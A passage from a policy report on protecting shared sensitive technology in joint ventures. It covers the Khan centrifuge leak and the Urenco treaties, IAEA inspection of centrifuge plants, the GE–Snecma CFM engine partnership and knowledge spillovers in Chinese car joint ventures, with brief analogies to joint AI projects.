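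Khan's work on the 4M is therefore well documented. The evidence that Pakistan used the design is less direct. It comes mainly from the trade journal *Nuclear Fuel*, whose experts saw a resemblance between the 4M and parts of the P-1, a Pakistani centrifuge that black-market dealers sold to Iran and Libya. Stop Wapenhandel reports this and lists three other designs that Khan was already thought to have taken, including the G-2, a German machine. If he did take it, West Germany lost its own design through a Dutch contractor whose staff it had no part in vetting.

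In November 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years for trying to obtain secret centrifuge data. An appeal court overturned the verdict because it was unclear whether he had received the summons, and in 1986 prosecutors decided against a new trial because too much time had passed. The courts had acquitted FDO and Van Doorne in 1984. Under the treaty, Britain and West Germany could only submit evidence.

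Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, later offered a different explanation. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* reports his claim that the Dutch authorities held back because the CIA asked them to. If that were true, the Dutch would have kept silent towards their partners on purpose, and better rules would have made no difference. But the claim rests on one man's memory. According to the proceedings of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, members noted in a January 2006 debate that the justice minister had found no sign of American influence in the records. They also complained that the criminal file on Khan had disappeared, so it can no longer be used to settle the question.

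### Bad rules or unapplied rules

In September 1979 the Joint Committee concluded that the common rules were "in principle adequate". It asked security experts to study some detailed improvements, tightened the monitoring of how each country applied the rules, and arranged for regular reports from the three national security authorities.

There is a good case for the committee's view. The rules required consent to involve an outsider, prompt notice of a suspected breach and minimum standards for handling papers, and the Dutch ignored all of them. A Dutch security officer had to retire because he had not told the committee about Khan. FDO's problems may also have predated the treaty. It emerged in 1987 that two Czech trainees might have had access to its secret centrifuge research from 1968 onwards.

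However, the committee was not neutral, because it was reviewing rules that it supervised and all three governments wanted the collaboration to continue. It had also asked Urenco, whose Dutch partner had hired FDO, to examine the security arrangements. Nonproarchive's *Pages 165-171 from FCO 96/1077* (2023) summarises a German letter of December 1979 reporting that the partnership's working group on security had objected that this task belonged to it, not to the company.

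The rules also had a serious weakness that the finding of adequacy overlooked. The consent rule worked only if the Dutch told the committee that a Pakistani was working on the project, and the reporting rule worked only if they admitted their own failure. Britain and West Germany had no independent way to find out either. The committee could demand reports from the Dutch security agency, but as far as the record shows, it did not use that power to check who worked for subcontractors. When the committee introduced regular reports in 1979, it conceded in practice that the old system had depended too much on each government's candour.

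The British file points to a deeper fault in the classification system. Officials assumed that anyone with the right security clearance could safely see material useful for making weapons. But clearances served a different purpose from controls on the spread of nuclear weapons, and the guidance for the two conflicted. In the 1960s the United States had pressed the Dutch and others to classify centrifuge technology, partly because it feared a foreigner would obtain the designs. *In het labyrint van de bureaucratie*, a chapter of a Leiden thesis, describes how Dutch and German officials drew up their secrecy guidelines in late 1960. They worried about classifying too much and confined secrecy as far as possible to the centrifuge itself. Their system sorted documents by how secret they were but did not account for which country a cleared reader might later return to. A joint AI project that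 relied on its members' existing clearances could make the same mistake.

Even a better check in 1972 might not have caught Khan, because it is unclear when he began to spy. Dalyell thought someone had persuaded him to spy in the mid-1970s. The British file found no grounds to think he collected information for Pakistan between 1972 and 1974, and Nonproarchive suggests that India's 1974 nuclear test may have changed his mind. The 1980 Dutch report did not find it proved that he had spied at all, and the British file records his own denial that he had passed the translated documents to Pakistan. VPRO, by contrast, treats him as a spy who made full use of his years at FDO. If the British dating is right, only repeated checks on staff could have exposed him, and FDO carried out no effective ones.

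The Joint Committee might also have approved Khan. According to the British file, officials may not have seen Pakistan as a likely maker of nuclear weapons even later in the 1970s. In 1972, a Pakistani metallurgist with European degrees could have looked harmless to all three governments, though any one of them could have refused him.

The duty to report a suspected breach was therefore probably the more valuable rule. By 1976 there was a witness, and Pakistan had yet to make most of its purchases. But a warning would have helped only if it led to action, and the Dutch record on that is poor. Dutch officials warned Van Doorne against exporting the steel tubes, but the tubes still left the country.

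## Centrifuges supplied and inspected without revealing their design

Urenco continued to take its technology abroad after the Khan leak. By 1990 it wanted to build a plant in the United States, and fifteen years later it went into partnership with its French rival. Both times, the three Almelo governments had to let another state host working centrifuges without enabling it to copy them. They had already faced a similar problem with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safeguards inspectors wanted to get close to the machines.

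### A Urenco plant in New Mexico

The American project began with an interim agreement in April 1990 (UK Treaty Series, 1990), which let Urenco send a planned American joint venture the classified and commercial information needed to apply for US licences. The main treaty was signed in Washington on 24 July 1992 and came into force on 1 February 1995, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Agreement regarding the establishment, construction and operation of a Uranium Enrichment installation*). It covers a plant in Eunice, New Mexico, which Urenco owns.

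The agreement, published in Tractatenblad as *Overeenkomst betreffende de vestiging, bouw en exploitatie van een installatie* (1992), puts most of the duties on the American side. Classified information goes first to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which must protect it at least as strictly as the senders did and cannot lower its classification without their consent (Article VIII). Only people authorised by the Commission or one of the three European security agencies may see it (Article IX). The United States may pass the technology on only to the other parties (Article VI), and its government may not use the information for any other purpose without their written consent (Article XI).

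Article VIII operates within US law, so the host state can still limit the protection, as it did when Congress ended the wartime exchange with Britain. If the United States expects to lose the legal power to keep commercial information confidential, it must give notice at once and then consult. The treaty has no arbitration clause, so consultation is the only remedy for a dispute about its meaning. If information leaks, the Commission must tell the Europeans without delay, but only the United States can investigate and prosecute. The Europeans therefore depend on the host to report its own failures, as they had depended on the Dutch.

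The treaty also had to address the risk that Urenco would lose access to information about its own centrifuges. Running a centrifuge produces data about its performance, and under US law some of those data are Restricted Data, a category of nuclear secrets that the government may not freely share with foreigners.

An annex to the treaty, reproduced in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994), lets Urenco receive only what it already knows. Urenco first writes a guide to the classified data it expects the plant to generate, based on its European plants. The guide includes what a failed centrifuge would reveal. The US government must review and accept the guide before any data is transferred. A classifier approved by the Commission then checks the plant's data against the guide and withholds anything that does not match. The Commission audits the transfers afterwards,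 usually once a year.

If held-back data look new, the US government consults the Europeans. The later version of the procedure, set out in the *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (UK Treaty Series, 2012), requires it to do so without disclosing the data. The Europeans then try to show that their companies would learn nothing from the unexpected result. If they fail, the data stay in the United States.

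Both versions acknowledge one gap in the screening. European specialists who provide technical support in the plant may see a result before the classifier screens it.

### One company to make the machines

The French nuclear company Areva enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, an older method that uses far more electricity than centrifuges, and wanted to replace its plant with centrifuges. Areva and Urenco agreed to share the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which would develop and make the machines. Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and France signed a treaty to govern ETC in Cardiff on 12 July 2005, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007). Orano, which took over Areva's nuclear fuel business, now owns half of ETC and Urenco owns the other half.

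ETC separates the people who know the design from the companies that use the machines. Urenco and Orano each run their own plants with centrifuges from ETC, and neither may develop centrifuges commercially elsewhere unless ETC has turned the project down. Article VII(2) obliges the governments to ensure that no shareholder gains access to classified information through its shares. The two companies still compete for customers. According to Urenco's *Governance*, the European Commission approved the venture on condition that joint ownership gave neither company commercially sensitive information about the other's enrichment business.

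A Quadripartite Committee of the four governments supervises ETC and, like the Joint Committee, must decide unanimously. It decides on any transfer of the technology outside the four countries, approves changes in the control of ETC and can give the company binding directives.

The Cardiff security rules partly corrected the faults that the Khan affair had exposed. Annex II now states openly that nobody from outside the four countries may see information graded "confidential" or higher unless the committee agrees. This requirement was missing from the published text of the Almelo treaty. A national agency that suspects a leak must promptly tell the committee and the other three agencies, and later report what it found and what it has done to prevent another.

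These rules would have covered only part of what Khan took, because some of the reports he carried home had only the lower grade of "restricted". They also still depend on each country applying them honestly.

### Who may open a centrifuge

Supply by ETC is close to black-box supply. ETC designs and builds the centrifuges, and the plant's owner runs them under licence with on-site help from ETC's specialists. None of the treaties specifies who may open a casing, but they treat the information built into a centrifuge or its parts as classified. Anyone who takes a machine apart therefore needs the same authorisation as someone reading a classified document.

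The host governments know more about the centrifuges than the term "black box" implies. The Europeans must give American authorities whatever information they need to license the plant and protect its secrets under US law, and France sits on the committee that sets ETC's classification rules. Both governments have the centrifuges on their own territory and could seize one, so the main thing preventing them from copying the machines is a promise not to use the information for anything else.

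The promise seems to have held, but neither host tested it much. The United States and France already had nuclear weapons and had enriched uranium by other means, so they had less to gain from the design than Pakistan did. A partner that badly wanted the technology would be a much harder test.

The treaties give the suppliers no right to take the machines back when cooperation ends, but the restrictions continue. The Washington treaty's first 30-year term ended in February 2025. It renews for 15 years unless one side gives a year's notice, and Verdragenbank lists no termination, so it should now run until 2040. Even if it ends, the duties on peaceful use, inspection, onward transfer and secrecy continue for as long as any of the technology or equipment remains in the United States or under its control. The Cardiff treaty runs until 2036 and then renews every ten years. A government that withdraws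 remains bound by its rules on peaceful use, inspection and secrecy until the parties agree on replacements.

This is stronger than the Quebec Agreement, whose consent rules ended when the partners replaced it in 1948. It still leaves a former partner with working machines, which it can run without the supplier's help until they begin to fail.

### The dispute over the cascade halls

Inspectors can check much of an enrichment plant without seeing a centrifuge. Uranium arrives in large steel cylinders and leaves in others, either as enriched product or as tails, the depleted remainder. Inspectors can weigh the cylinders and measure samples to see whether the uranium going in matches the uranium coming out.

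This accounting cannot show what happens between the two. An operator might rearrange the pipes so that gas passes through more stages and emerges at bomb grade, or feed in unrecorded uranium. To check for this, inspectors need to enter the cascade halls. Operators feared what inspectors might learn there, because even with the casings closed, a visitor who can count the machines and knows the plant's output can estimate how much each one produces, and can see from the pipes how they are connected.

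Disagreement over access delayed a common inspection method for more than a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), a study of released American, British and German government papers. In November 1980 six countries with centrifuge technology (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, to settle the disagreement. Among other disputes, West Germany and Japan differed with the United States over whether safeguards should look for undeclared material and activities at all.

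The three Almelo partners also quarrelled with each other, spending the first year trying to form a joint position and failing completely on some issues. Walker reports that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would agree inspection terms for the Almelo plant with the inspectors against their partners' wishes. This threatened all three because they shared secrets, and an inspector in the Dutch plant might learn about machines that the British and Germans had helped to design. But the plant was on Dutch territory, and the Dutch apparently could have gone ahead.

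Walker accepts that the partnership delayed an agreement on inspecting Almelo, but thinks the result was worth more than anything the Dutch would have negotiated alone. His judgement is reasonable, though nobody can test it. He counts the partnership's value in preventing the spread of weapons as a benefit, and the Khan affair makes that value harder to assess.

### Short-notice visits

The project concluded on 4 February 1983. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984), which is based on the project's own text, calls the method "limited-frequency unannounced access". Inspectors continue their accounting outside the halls, and a limited number of times a year they can also ask to enter the cascade area without advance warning. The operator must let them in within about two hours, which is too little time to dismantle an illicit arrangement of pipes. The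 participants, including Britain and the United States, which already had nuclear weapons, all committed to accepting the method at their plants.

Inside, the inspectors follow an agreed route and compare what they see with the layout the operator has declared. They look for new connections between cascades, unexpected valves, and extra points where someone could feed gas in or draw it off, but they do not see inside the machines.

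Inspectors can also measure the gas through the wall of a pipe. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a known energy, so a detector beside the pipe shows roughly how much uranium-235 is inside. A second measurement gives the total amount of uranium, and the ratio of the two is the level of enrichment. The method is difficult because the gas is thin and uranium stuck to the pipe wall adds to the signal. But inspectors need to know only whether the pipe contains highly enriched uranium, which doesn't require a precise figure, and a yes or no reveals very little about the centrifuge. Designers of checks on AI models have looked for tests that similarly reveal very little about the model.

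According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the project found that the approach met the IAEA's aims while minimising the risk of revealing sensitive information, and that it should apply equally to everyone with the technology. Putting the approach into practice took longer. Demetrius Perricos, an IAEA official, recalls in PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants* that in 1985 he was still negotiating with the Urenco countries and the United States.

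### What the visits can miss

The most important gap is that an operator could secretly feed in extra uranium and enrich it to the declared reactor-grade level. The detector on the pipe would show nothing wrong, so the inspectors would have to notice the extra cylinders. The operator could then send the hidden product to another plant for further enrichment, with most of the enrichment needed for bomb material already done.

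An operator could also misuse a plant quickly between visits. Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units, and it takes about 5,000 of them to turn natural uranium into enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. A plant with a capacity of a million units a year does that much work in less than two days. Rearranging the cascades would take more time, and the operator could not know when the next visit would come. Visits a few times a year can therefore discourage misuse, but they may not catch it in time. The project designed its method for plants that were running or firmly planned in the early 1980s, and the problem has grown as plants have become larger.

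The inspections cover only plants that a government has declared. In states with nuclear weapons, the IAEA chooses which plants to inspect from a government's list. The Washington treaty requires the United States to list the Urenco plant, but requires the parties only to use their "best endeavors" to ensure that the plant receives the same inspections as Urenco's plants in Europe.

Safeguards also track uranium, not knowledge. Even a perfect inspection at Almelo would have found no uranium missing while Khan was translating the centrifuge design.

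### Britain's request of June 2026

Inspectors can report that a plant is making submarine fuel, but the treaties determine whether it is allowed to. On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help rebuild a supply of reactor fuel for defence purposes. Britain's naval reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, Britain stopped making military highly enriched uranium in 1962 and has since relied on the United States, which stopped producing it altogether in 1992. The panel links the request to doubts about future American supplies.

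The peaceful-use duties differ according to who is using the technology.

| User | Clause | What it prohibits | Does it rule out submarine fuel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and the Netherlands | Almelo VI(1), Cardiff IV(1) | Using the technology to acquire nuclear weapons | No |
| Urenco and other joint enterprises | Almelo VI(2) | Making weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons | No |
| Plants in France using ETC's machines | Cardiff IV(2) | Making weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons | No |
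| The plant in the United States | Washington III | Any use that is not peaceful and non-explosive | Probably |
| A plant owned by the British government | None | Nothing, for Britain's own use | No |

The strictest duty falls on the United States, which joined as a customer. American policy is consistent with that duty. Urenco (2017) describes its American plant as enriching uranium for civil power, and the US government has commissioned a separate pilot plant from the contractor BWXT to make highly enriched uranium for military use. The United States may have wanted its own technology anyway, so this is weak evidence that the treaty restrained it.

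Britain has more freedom because it already had nuclear weapons when the partners wrote the Almelo treaty. Its existing Urenco plant at Capenhurst would still be a poor place to make submarine fuel. The treaty does not forbid this, but it requires safeguards, and the panel thinks the other owners are unlikely to approve military production in a company founded for civil purposes.

A separate government plant would avoid both obstacles. The Almelo ban on using the centrifuge outside the partnership covers only commercial use, and a plant making fuel for the Royal Navy would sell nothing. The plant would not be a joint enterprise either, so the ban on making uranium for weapons and the duty to accept safeguards would not apply. On the panel's reading, Britain could even use such a plant to make material for bombs without breaching the Almelo or Cardiff treaty.

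Article IX(2) of the Cardiff treaty might complicate this, because it lets a government use information it receives under the treaty only for the collaboration in ETC, unless the parties agree otherwise. The clause could prevent Britain from using ETC's information to design its own machines. It would restrict a plant less if the plant bought finished centrifuges and never learned how they worked. Black-box supply, which protects the design, would therefore make the military use legally easier.

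Britain would still need ETC to sell it the machines. The Cardiff treaty protects Urenco's and Orano's right to receive centrifuges for their own enrichment business, but not a government's right to receive them for its navy. The panel concludes that the Netherlands, Germany or France could try to stop the sale by telling its representatives in the companies how to vote.

Their power to do so is uneven. Orano owns half of ETC, enough to block any decision that needs a majority. The Dutch government owns a third of Urenco, which owns the other half, so it indirectly owns only a sixth of ETC. Whether that is enough to block a decision depends on Urenco's shareholder agreements. The German government owns no shares and would have to persuade the utilities RWE and E.ON, which own the German third of Urenco. Britain could also challenge a refusal under Article II(7) of the Cardiff treaty, which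 requires the governments to ensure that ETC does not discriminate between customers within the four countries. But any of the governments could keep the dispute from arbitration on security grounds, as under the Almelo treaty.

France has little reason to object. The panel reports that France's own enrichment plant, which uses ETC's centrifuges, already supplies lower-enriched uranium for French naval reactors. The partners also have a valuable business to protect. Urenco's order book grew by 28 per cent in six months to €27.3 billion, according to its *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026).

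On the day of the announcement, the Dutch foreign minister responded in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Berendsen, 2026). He wrote that when Urenco was founded, Britain had reserved the right to use its technology for national defence. He also wrote that Urenco was obliged to cooperate, that this was compatible with international law, and that the British plan contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. An accompanying memo withheld further details because of the nature of the subject. The Dutch government gave no sign that it would seek parliament's approval. Germany had not commented publicly when the panel published its analysis.

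The minister's claim goes further than the treaty clauses, which leave Britain free to build a military plant but do not oblige Urenco to help. Any such obligation must come from the reservation he described or from another agreement, and the panel could not establish whether anyone had put the reservation in writing in 1970.

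## The CFM jet engine venture

CFM International, the French-American company that makes engines for the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320, began with a secret that belonged to one side, whereas Urenco's partners guarded a technology they had developed together. General Electric (GE) brought an engine core it was developing for an American bomber, and the American government had to decide how much of it GE could share with a French state company.

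### The bomber's core

The engine of a modern airliner has a large fan at the front, which pushes most of the air around the core. Inside the core, a high-pressure compressor squeezes the remaining air and a combustor burns fuel in it. A high-pressure turbine uses some of the energy of the hot gas to turn the compressor. The gas then passes through a low-pressure turbine, which turns the fan.

An engine core that runs hotter and compresses the air more produces more power for its size and fuel. It also needs turbine blades that survive in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and few companies know how to make them. The US National Academies' *Competitive Assessment of Technology*, a 1980s study, notes that many technologies in airliner engines also suit fighters. Tyson's *Export Control Reform*, a memorandum to President Clinton, shows that US officials were still arguing in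 the 1990s over whether to control some of this "hot-section" technology as a munition.

Snecma, the French state-owned maker of military engines, wanted to enter the airliner market. According to *'Bowled Over With A Feather'* (Kennedy, 2019), GE's own account of the partnership, Snecma's executives proposed a joint engine in Boston in April 1970, after talks with Rolls-Royce and Pratt & Whitney had failed. GE wanted an ally in Europe. No host government had made the partnership a condition of doing business for either firm. They agreed to build the engine around the core of the F101, which GE was developing for the US Air Force's B-1 bomber.

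### From refusal to approval

GE applied for an export licence in August 1972, and Washington refused it that October. Accounts of the reasons differ. The trade publication FlightGlobal says the Defense Department feared the technology would reach the Russians. According to Kennedy, Treasury Secretary George Shultz objected to giving a foreign government critical American-funded technology years before the bomber entered service. *GE Gets OK To Build Jet Engines With French* (1973), a New York Times report printed in The Cincinnati Enquirer, adds the fear that joint production would eliminate American jobs.

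Early in 1973 GE offered a compromise. Nixon's assistant for international economic affairs described it in a memorandum to the President, *Revised Proposal for Export of the B–1 Bomber Engine to France* (Flanigan). GE would postpone the export of the core from 1973 to late 1974. It would take charge of integration (making all the parts function as one engine) and do the most sensitive testing in the United States. The Defense Department thought the plan still lacked adequate physical safeguards and a formal agreement between the two governments would reduce the risk further.

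The memorandum also discussed development costs and repayment to the government. The new engine would cost about $350 million to develop, and neither GE nor its American rival Pratt & Whitney seemed willing to pay for such an engine alone. The US government had already spent about $100 million on the relevant part of the bomber's core, and GE's contract entitled it to recover $45–50 million of this from foreign commercial sales. GE offered a royalty of $20,000 per engine, which it expected to bring in about $80 million, implying sales of about 4,000 engines. The Defense Department wanted about $100 million, half of it before any sales. But the law did not allow officials to refuse a licence on the grounds that the repayment was too low.

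The State Department wanted to grant the licence as GE had requested. The Defense Department preferred an all-American engine and asked Nixon not to decide at his coming summit with the French president, Georges Pompidou. Flanigan recommended approval, subject to an agreement on the physical security of the technology. He argued that American participation would make the Europeans less likely to form their own engine consortium. Henry Kissinger and Roy Ash, the budget director, agreed with him, as did Shultz, the minister whom Kennedy associates with the refusal.

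Nixon chose Flanigan's option and told Pompidou at their summit in Iceland. The formal decision of 4 June 1973 required an agreement with France on physical security and the protection of the technology, and an understanding that France would not seek new European tariffs on American aircraft. Washington thus used its power over the licence to win a trade concession as well as to protect the technology.

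A GE spokesman said that making the core in America and shipping it to France for completion would keep the technology "shared and still protected". The plan resembled the black-box supply of centrifuges, but its strictest terms, on timing and testing, were temporary. *CFM56 Turbofan Engines*, a 1976 engineering paper on the programme, reports that four engines were on test, two of them in France.

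### Two halves of an engine

The two firms signed their agreement in January 1974 and founded CFM that September, with equal shares. GE makes the core. Snecma, called Safran since 2005, makes the fan, the gearbox, and the low-pressure compressor and turbine. *La saga du CFM 56* (Alesi and Joyez), a presentation by CFM engineers, reports that each partner designs, certifies and builds its own modules and writes their maintenance documents for customers.

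According to FlightGlobal, the partners in CFM share little. Each firm owns the intellectual property in its own technology, and CFM has almost no staff or assets. The parents lend it people and divide the revenue equally, but each bears its own costs, so a firm that makes its half more cheaply keeps the savings. The partners have no joint laboratory from which one could take the other's designs.

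Because the two firms hold equal shares, neither can outvote the other, and both must agree to the terms of customers' contracts. GE has more technical authority because it is responsible for integration, and Alesi recalls his GE counterpart's maxim that "Engineering is not a democratic process".

The division also makes the partnership hard to leave, because neither firm owns a complete engine. In the 1970s, leaving would have been harder for Snecma than for GE, which already built whole airliner engines. The partnership nevertheless survived five years without an order. According to FlightGlobal, the partners were weeks from shelving the engine when U.S. airlines chose it in 1979 to replace the engines on their DC-8s.

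The firms have to share some information for the parts to fit. Snecma's low-pressure turbine sits in the gas leaving GE's core, so Snecma's designers need to know the temperature, pressure and flow of that gas. GE's designers need the same facts about the air that Snecma's compressor feeds into the core. The shaft between Snecma's turbine and its fan runs through the middle of the core, so the firms must agree on its size and how it vibrates. Engineers call the boundaries between modules interfaces, and the 1976 paper treats how to define and control them as a separate subject. Each firm can tell the other how its module behaves at an interface without explaining how it casts, cools or coats a blade.

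In practice the firms reveal more than this minimum. FlightGlobal reports that their engineers talk openly with each other about technology and suppliers, but the firms keep suppliers' prices and their own costs to themselves. The French factory assembles complete engines around cores that GE has already built. Airlines own the engines they buy, and their mechanics or contractors open them for overhaul, so CFM cannot hide the shape of its parts the way the centrifuge makers try to. Its main protection is that people cannot learn how to make a turbine blade just by looking at one.

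### Safety orders from outside the partnership

Aviation regulators impose the binding safety duties on CFM. An engine needs a type certificate, an official approval of its design, before airlines can use it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Working Arrangement for CFM International SA* (2018) describes how the agency and its European counterpart, EASA, share the work. CFM's French legal entity holds the certificates, so the regulators have one company to address, whichever partner made a faulty part. The authority in each partner's country handles any later enforcement against that partner over how it made a part.

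The regulators normally accept each other's findings without repeating the work, but each remains responsible for its own certificates and can order repairs under its own law. CFM and its parents must report failures and defects to both. If a regulator hears of a problem from anyone else, it must tell the other "without delay", unless it knows that the other has been told. Britain and West Germany had no such second channel in the Khan affair.

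The safety rules also require the partners to share information. Both regulators work from a single list of the engine's parts, and both factories must have access to records of parts that differ from the approved design. The system still depends on the companies' honesty and skill, because the FAA can let an authorised unit inside GE manage CFM's certification projects.

On 17 April 2018 a fan blade broke in a CFM56-7B engine on Southwest Airlines flight 1380. Fragments of the engine's cover hit the aircraft and knocked out a cabin window, and one passenger died, according to US accident investigators (NTSB, 2019). The fan is part of Safran's half of the engine. *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization* (NTSB, 2019) shows that a crack had grown over about 20,000 flights in the dovetail, the root that holds the blade in place. Inspectors missed the crack at the blade's last overhaul,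 in 2012, and the method they used probably could not have found it.

A similar blade had failed on another Southwest aircraft in August 2016. The response to that failure shows how a manufacturer's advice differs from a regulator's order.

| Date | Step | Binding on airlines? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | CFM introduces an ultrasonic test that can find cracks with the engine still on the wing | No |
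| August 2017 | The FAA proposes an order in response to the 2016 failure | No |
| 20 April 2018 | CFM recommends repeated tests, including on engines with fewer than 30,000 flights | No |
| 20 April 2018 | The FAA orders one test within 20 days on engines with 30,000 flights or more | Yes |
| May 2018 | The FAA orders first and repeated tests on a wider group of engines | Yes |

The FAA issued the emergency order, published in the Federal Register (2018), under an act of Congress that charges it with promoting safe flight. The order covered 532 engines on American aircraft, at an estimated cost of $170 per engine, and airlines had to remove any cracked blade before the next flight. CFM's own advice went further, but American airlines did not legally have to follow it until the FAA made it compulsory. By November 2019 the FAA and EASA had issued ten orders on the blades, and 23 blades were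 known to have cracked.

The regulators were strict, but they acted late. AIN's *FAA Issues Emergency AD on CFM56 Turbofans* (2018) confirms that when the passenger died, the industry was still expecting the order proposed after the 2016 failure. The accident engine's blades had made 32,636 flights, so the emergency order would have covered them. Inspections under a similar order in 2017 might have found the crack.

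The FAA is still revising the rules. According to *The FAA Wants to Look Deeper Into the 737NG's Fan Blades* (de Vries, 2026), it proposed on 31 July 2026 testing more of the blade's root on an estimated 4,553 engines. Three weeks earlier, a CFM56-7B engine had failed on a Ryanair flight from Thessaloniki, and debris broke a window. The FAA said it had no factual information linking that failure to the cracks.

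These powers work because airlines need the regulators' permission to fly. Regulators would have the same power over the partners in a joint AI project only if the law required similar permission to run the model.

### What Snecma learned

The separation seems to have protected the core for at least the first decade. The National Academies found that Snecma's share of the CFM56 matched the standards of American manufacturers. But Snecma still lacked a complete technology base, particularly in advanced compressors, combustors and high-temperature turbines, the parts GE had kept. Its planned fighter engine, the M88, lagged the latest American ones by about eight to ten years.

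Working next to the core had not taught Snecma to build one of equal quality, although a shortage of money may also have held it back. The histories by Kennedy and FlightGlobal mention no leak to Moscow, but a company history and an anniversary feature are unlikely to report one.

In the mid-1990s, Moxon reported in *Flight International* that Snecma's new chairman, Bernard Dufour, wanted the company to lead development of the core for a larger CFM engine, reversing the partners' roles. GE said it had "absolutely no problem" with the idea, as it was already spending $1 billion a year on other engines. Snecma was preparing to test a core of its own, with money from the French defence and transport ministries. It is hard to say how much of this ability came from working with GE, since Snecma had also built military engines for decades and the state was paying for its research.

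Relations soon worsened. In April 1996 Airbus signed an exclusive agreement with GE to study an engine for a larger A340, which set back Snecma's plans. Dufour then agreed to study a small engine with Pratt & Whitney Canada that would compete with one of GE's. Sedbon, also in *Flight International*, relayed French reports that GE's chairman, Jack Welch, had urged the French ministries to make Dufour drop the agreement. GE declined to comment.

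Dufour left that year after clashes with the government, partly over its plans to privatise Snecma. FlightGlobal attributed his departure mainly to the deterioration in relations with GE. GE had no vote over who ran Snecma, but the French state did, and it evidently valued the partnership more than Dufour's independence.

Safran's independent skill has helped the partnership when Safran has used it on its own half of the engine. For the LEAP, which succeeded the CFM56 and entered service in 2016, Safran contributed its own technology for weaving fan blades from carbon fibre. Since 2021 the firms have been developing technology for the next engine and have extended their partnership to 2050. They now also work together on the ceramic composites used in the hottest parts of the engine, which is close to the secrets the US government set out to protect in 1972.

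## Joint ventures in China and the disputes over technology transfer

GE and Snecma chose each other, but a foreign car maker that wanted to build cars in China had much less choice. For most of four decades, it had to share ownership with a Chinese firm. The government let foreign firms into the market and expected their local partners to learn the technology in return, a bargain that economists call quid pro quo. Thousands of companies in many industries formed joint ventures on similar terms. This lets economists estimate how much knowledge leaked by comparing Chinese firms with and without foreign partners, which they cannot do for a single bomb project or centrifuge company.

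### Technology in exchange for a market

*Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) reports that China built only about 2,600 passenger vehicles in 1978. General Motors sent the first foreign delegation that October, and Chinese officials got the idea of a joint venture from the meeting. The foreign firm would contribute designs and know-how, and the Chinese firm would contribute factories and workers.

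Chinese firms learned little from the early ventures. China's tariff on imported cars was about 250 per cent, and foreign firms avoided it by shipping kits of parts for local workers to assemble. A kit works rather like black-box supply, because workers can put a car together without learning how to design an engine or cast its block. In 1994 the government's new policy for the car industry banned kits, required research centres in China and the use of local parts, and capped the foreign share of a venture at 50 per cent.

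Under that cap, a foreign firm could not outvote its partner. The partner was always a state-owned company, so the government had considerable influence over a venture's main decisions. Foreign firms kept some control over information by giving each product line to only one venture. Volkswagen, for example, had two partners and gave the Passat to one and the Jetta to the other.

A foreign firm that supplies technology to a joint venture has agreed to that transfer. Leakage begins when the knowledge spreads to the Chinese parent company's own products or to other Chinese firms.

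### What Chinese car makers learned

Bai and colleagues used annual surveys of new-car owners in more than 50 Chinese cities, run by the market research firm J.D. Power from 2001 to 2014. Owners reported faults in the first 90 days and rated features such as the engine, the seats and fuel economy. The surveys covered models that made up over 90 per cent of the market. Cars from Chinese firms with a foreign partner were the worst of the three groups at the start, but by the end they were better than cars from Chinese firms without one.

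| Maker | Defects per 100 cars, 2001–2003 | Defects per 100 cars, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 276 | 95 |
| Chinese firms with a foreign partner (own brands) | 485 | 123 |
| Chinese firms without a foreign partner | 348 | 133 |

These figures do not show that the partners learned from the ventures. All the partners were state-owned, so they may have differed from other firms in many ways, and they sold almost no cars of their own before the ventures began. Bai and colleagues therefore looked at each car's relative strengths. BMW's venture with the Chinese firm Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with First Auto Works (FAW) makes cars that use little fuel. If knowledge passes from the ventures to the partners, Brilliance's own cars should be better on engines than on other things, and FAW's should be better on fuel economy.

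To test this, the researchers first measured how far each model scored above or below its own average on 19 aspects of quality, after adjusting for what was normal for that type of car in that year. They then paired each Chinese-brand model with every joint-venture model from the same year, which produced 13,946 distinct pairs, and compared the 723 pairs whose makers were partners with the rest.

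When a joint venture's car model scored one standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary) higher on some aspect, the Chinese partner's own models of the same type scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese firms' models did. The figure for two models made by the same joint venture was 0.584. The partner's cars therefore resembled the joint venture's cars about 17 per cent as strongly as the joint venture's cars resembled each other.

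The study's headline result is that the link to a foreign partner explains about 8.3 per cent of the improvement in the Chinese partners' own cars between 2001 and 2014. In 2001 those cars had 498 defects per 100, while joint-venture cars averaged 179 over the whole period. Multiplying the gap of 319 by 0.098, the rate at which partners picked up particular strengths, gives about 31 defects, out of a total improvement of 375. The calculation assumes that partners close the overall gap at that same rate, which cannot be confirmed from the data. It also leaves out whatever all Chinese car makers learned from having foreign firms in the country, so total leakage was probably larger.

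Bai and colleagues tested several other explanations for the resemblance. The pattern was confined to ventures formed before 2000, most of them set up when the Chinese firms had hardly any experience of passenger cars, which makes it less likely that partners chose each other for strengths they already shared. It persisted even when the two firms' factories were in different provinces. The partners' cars also did not compete for the same buyers as the ventures' cars, which cost much more.

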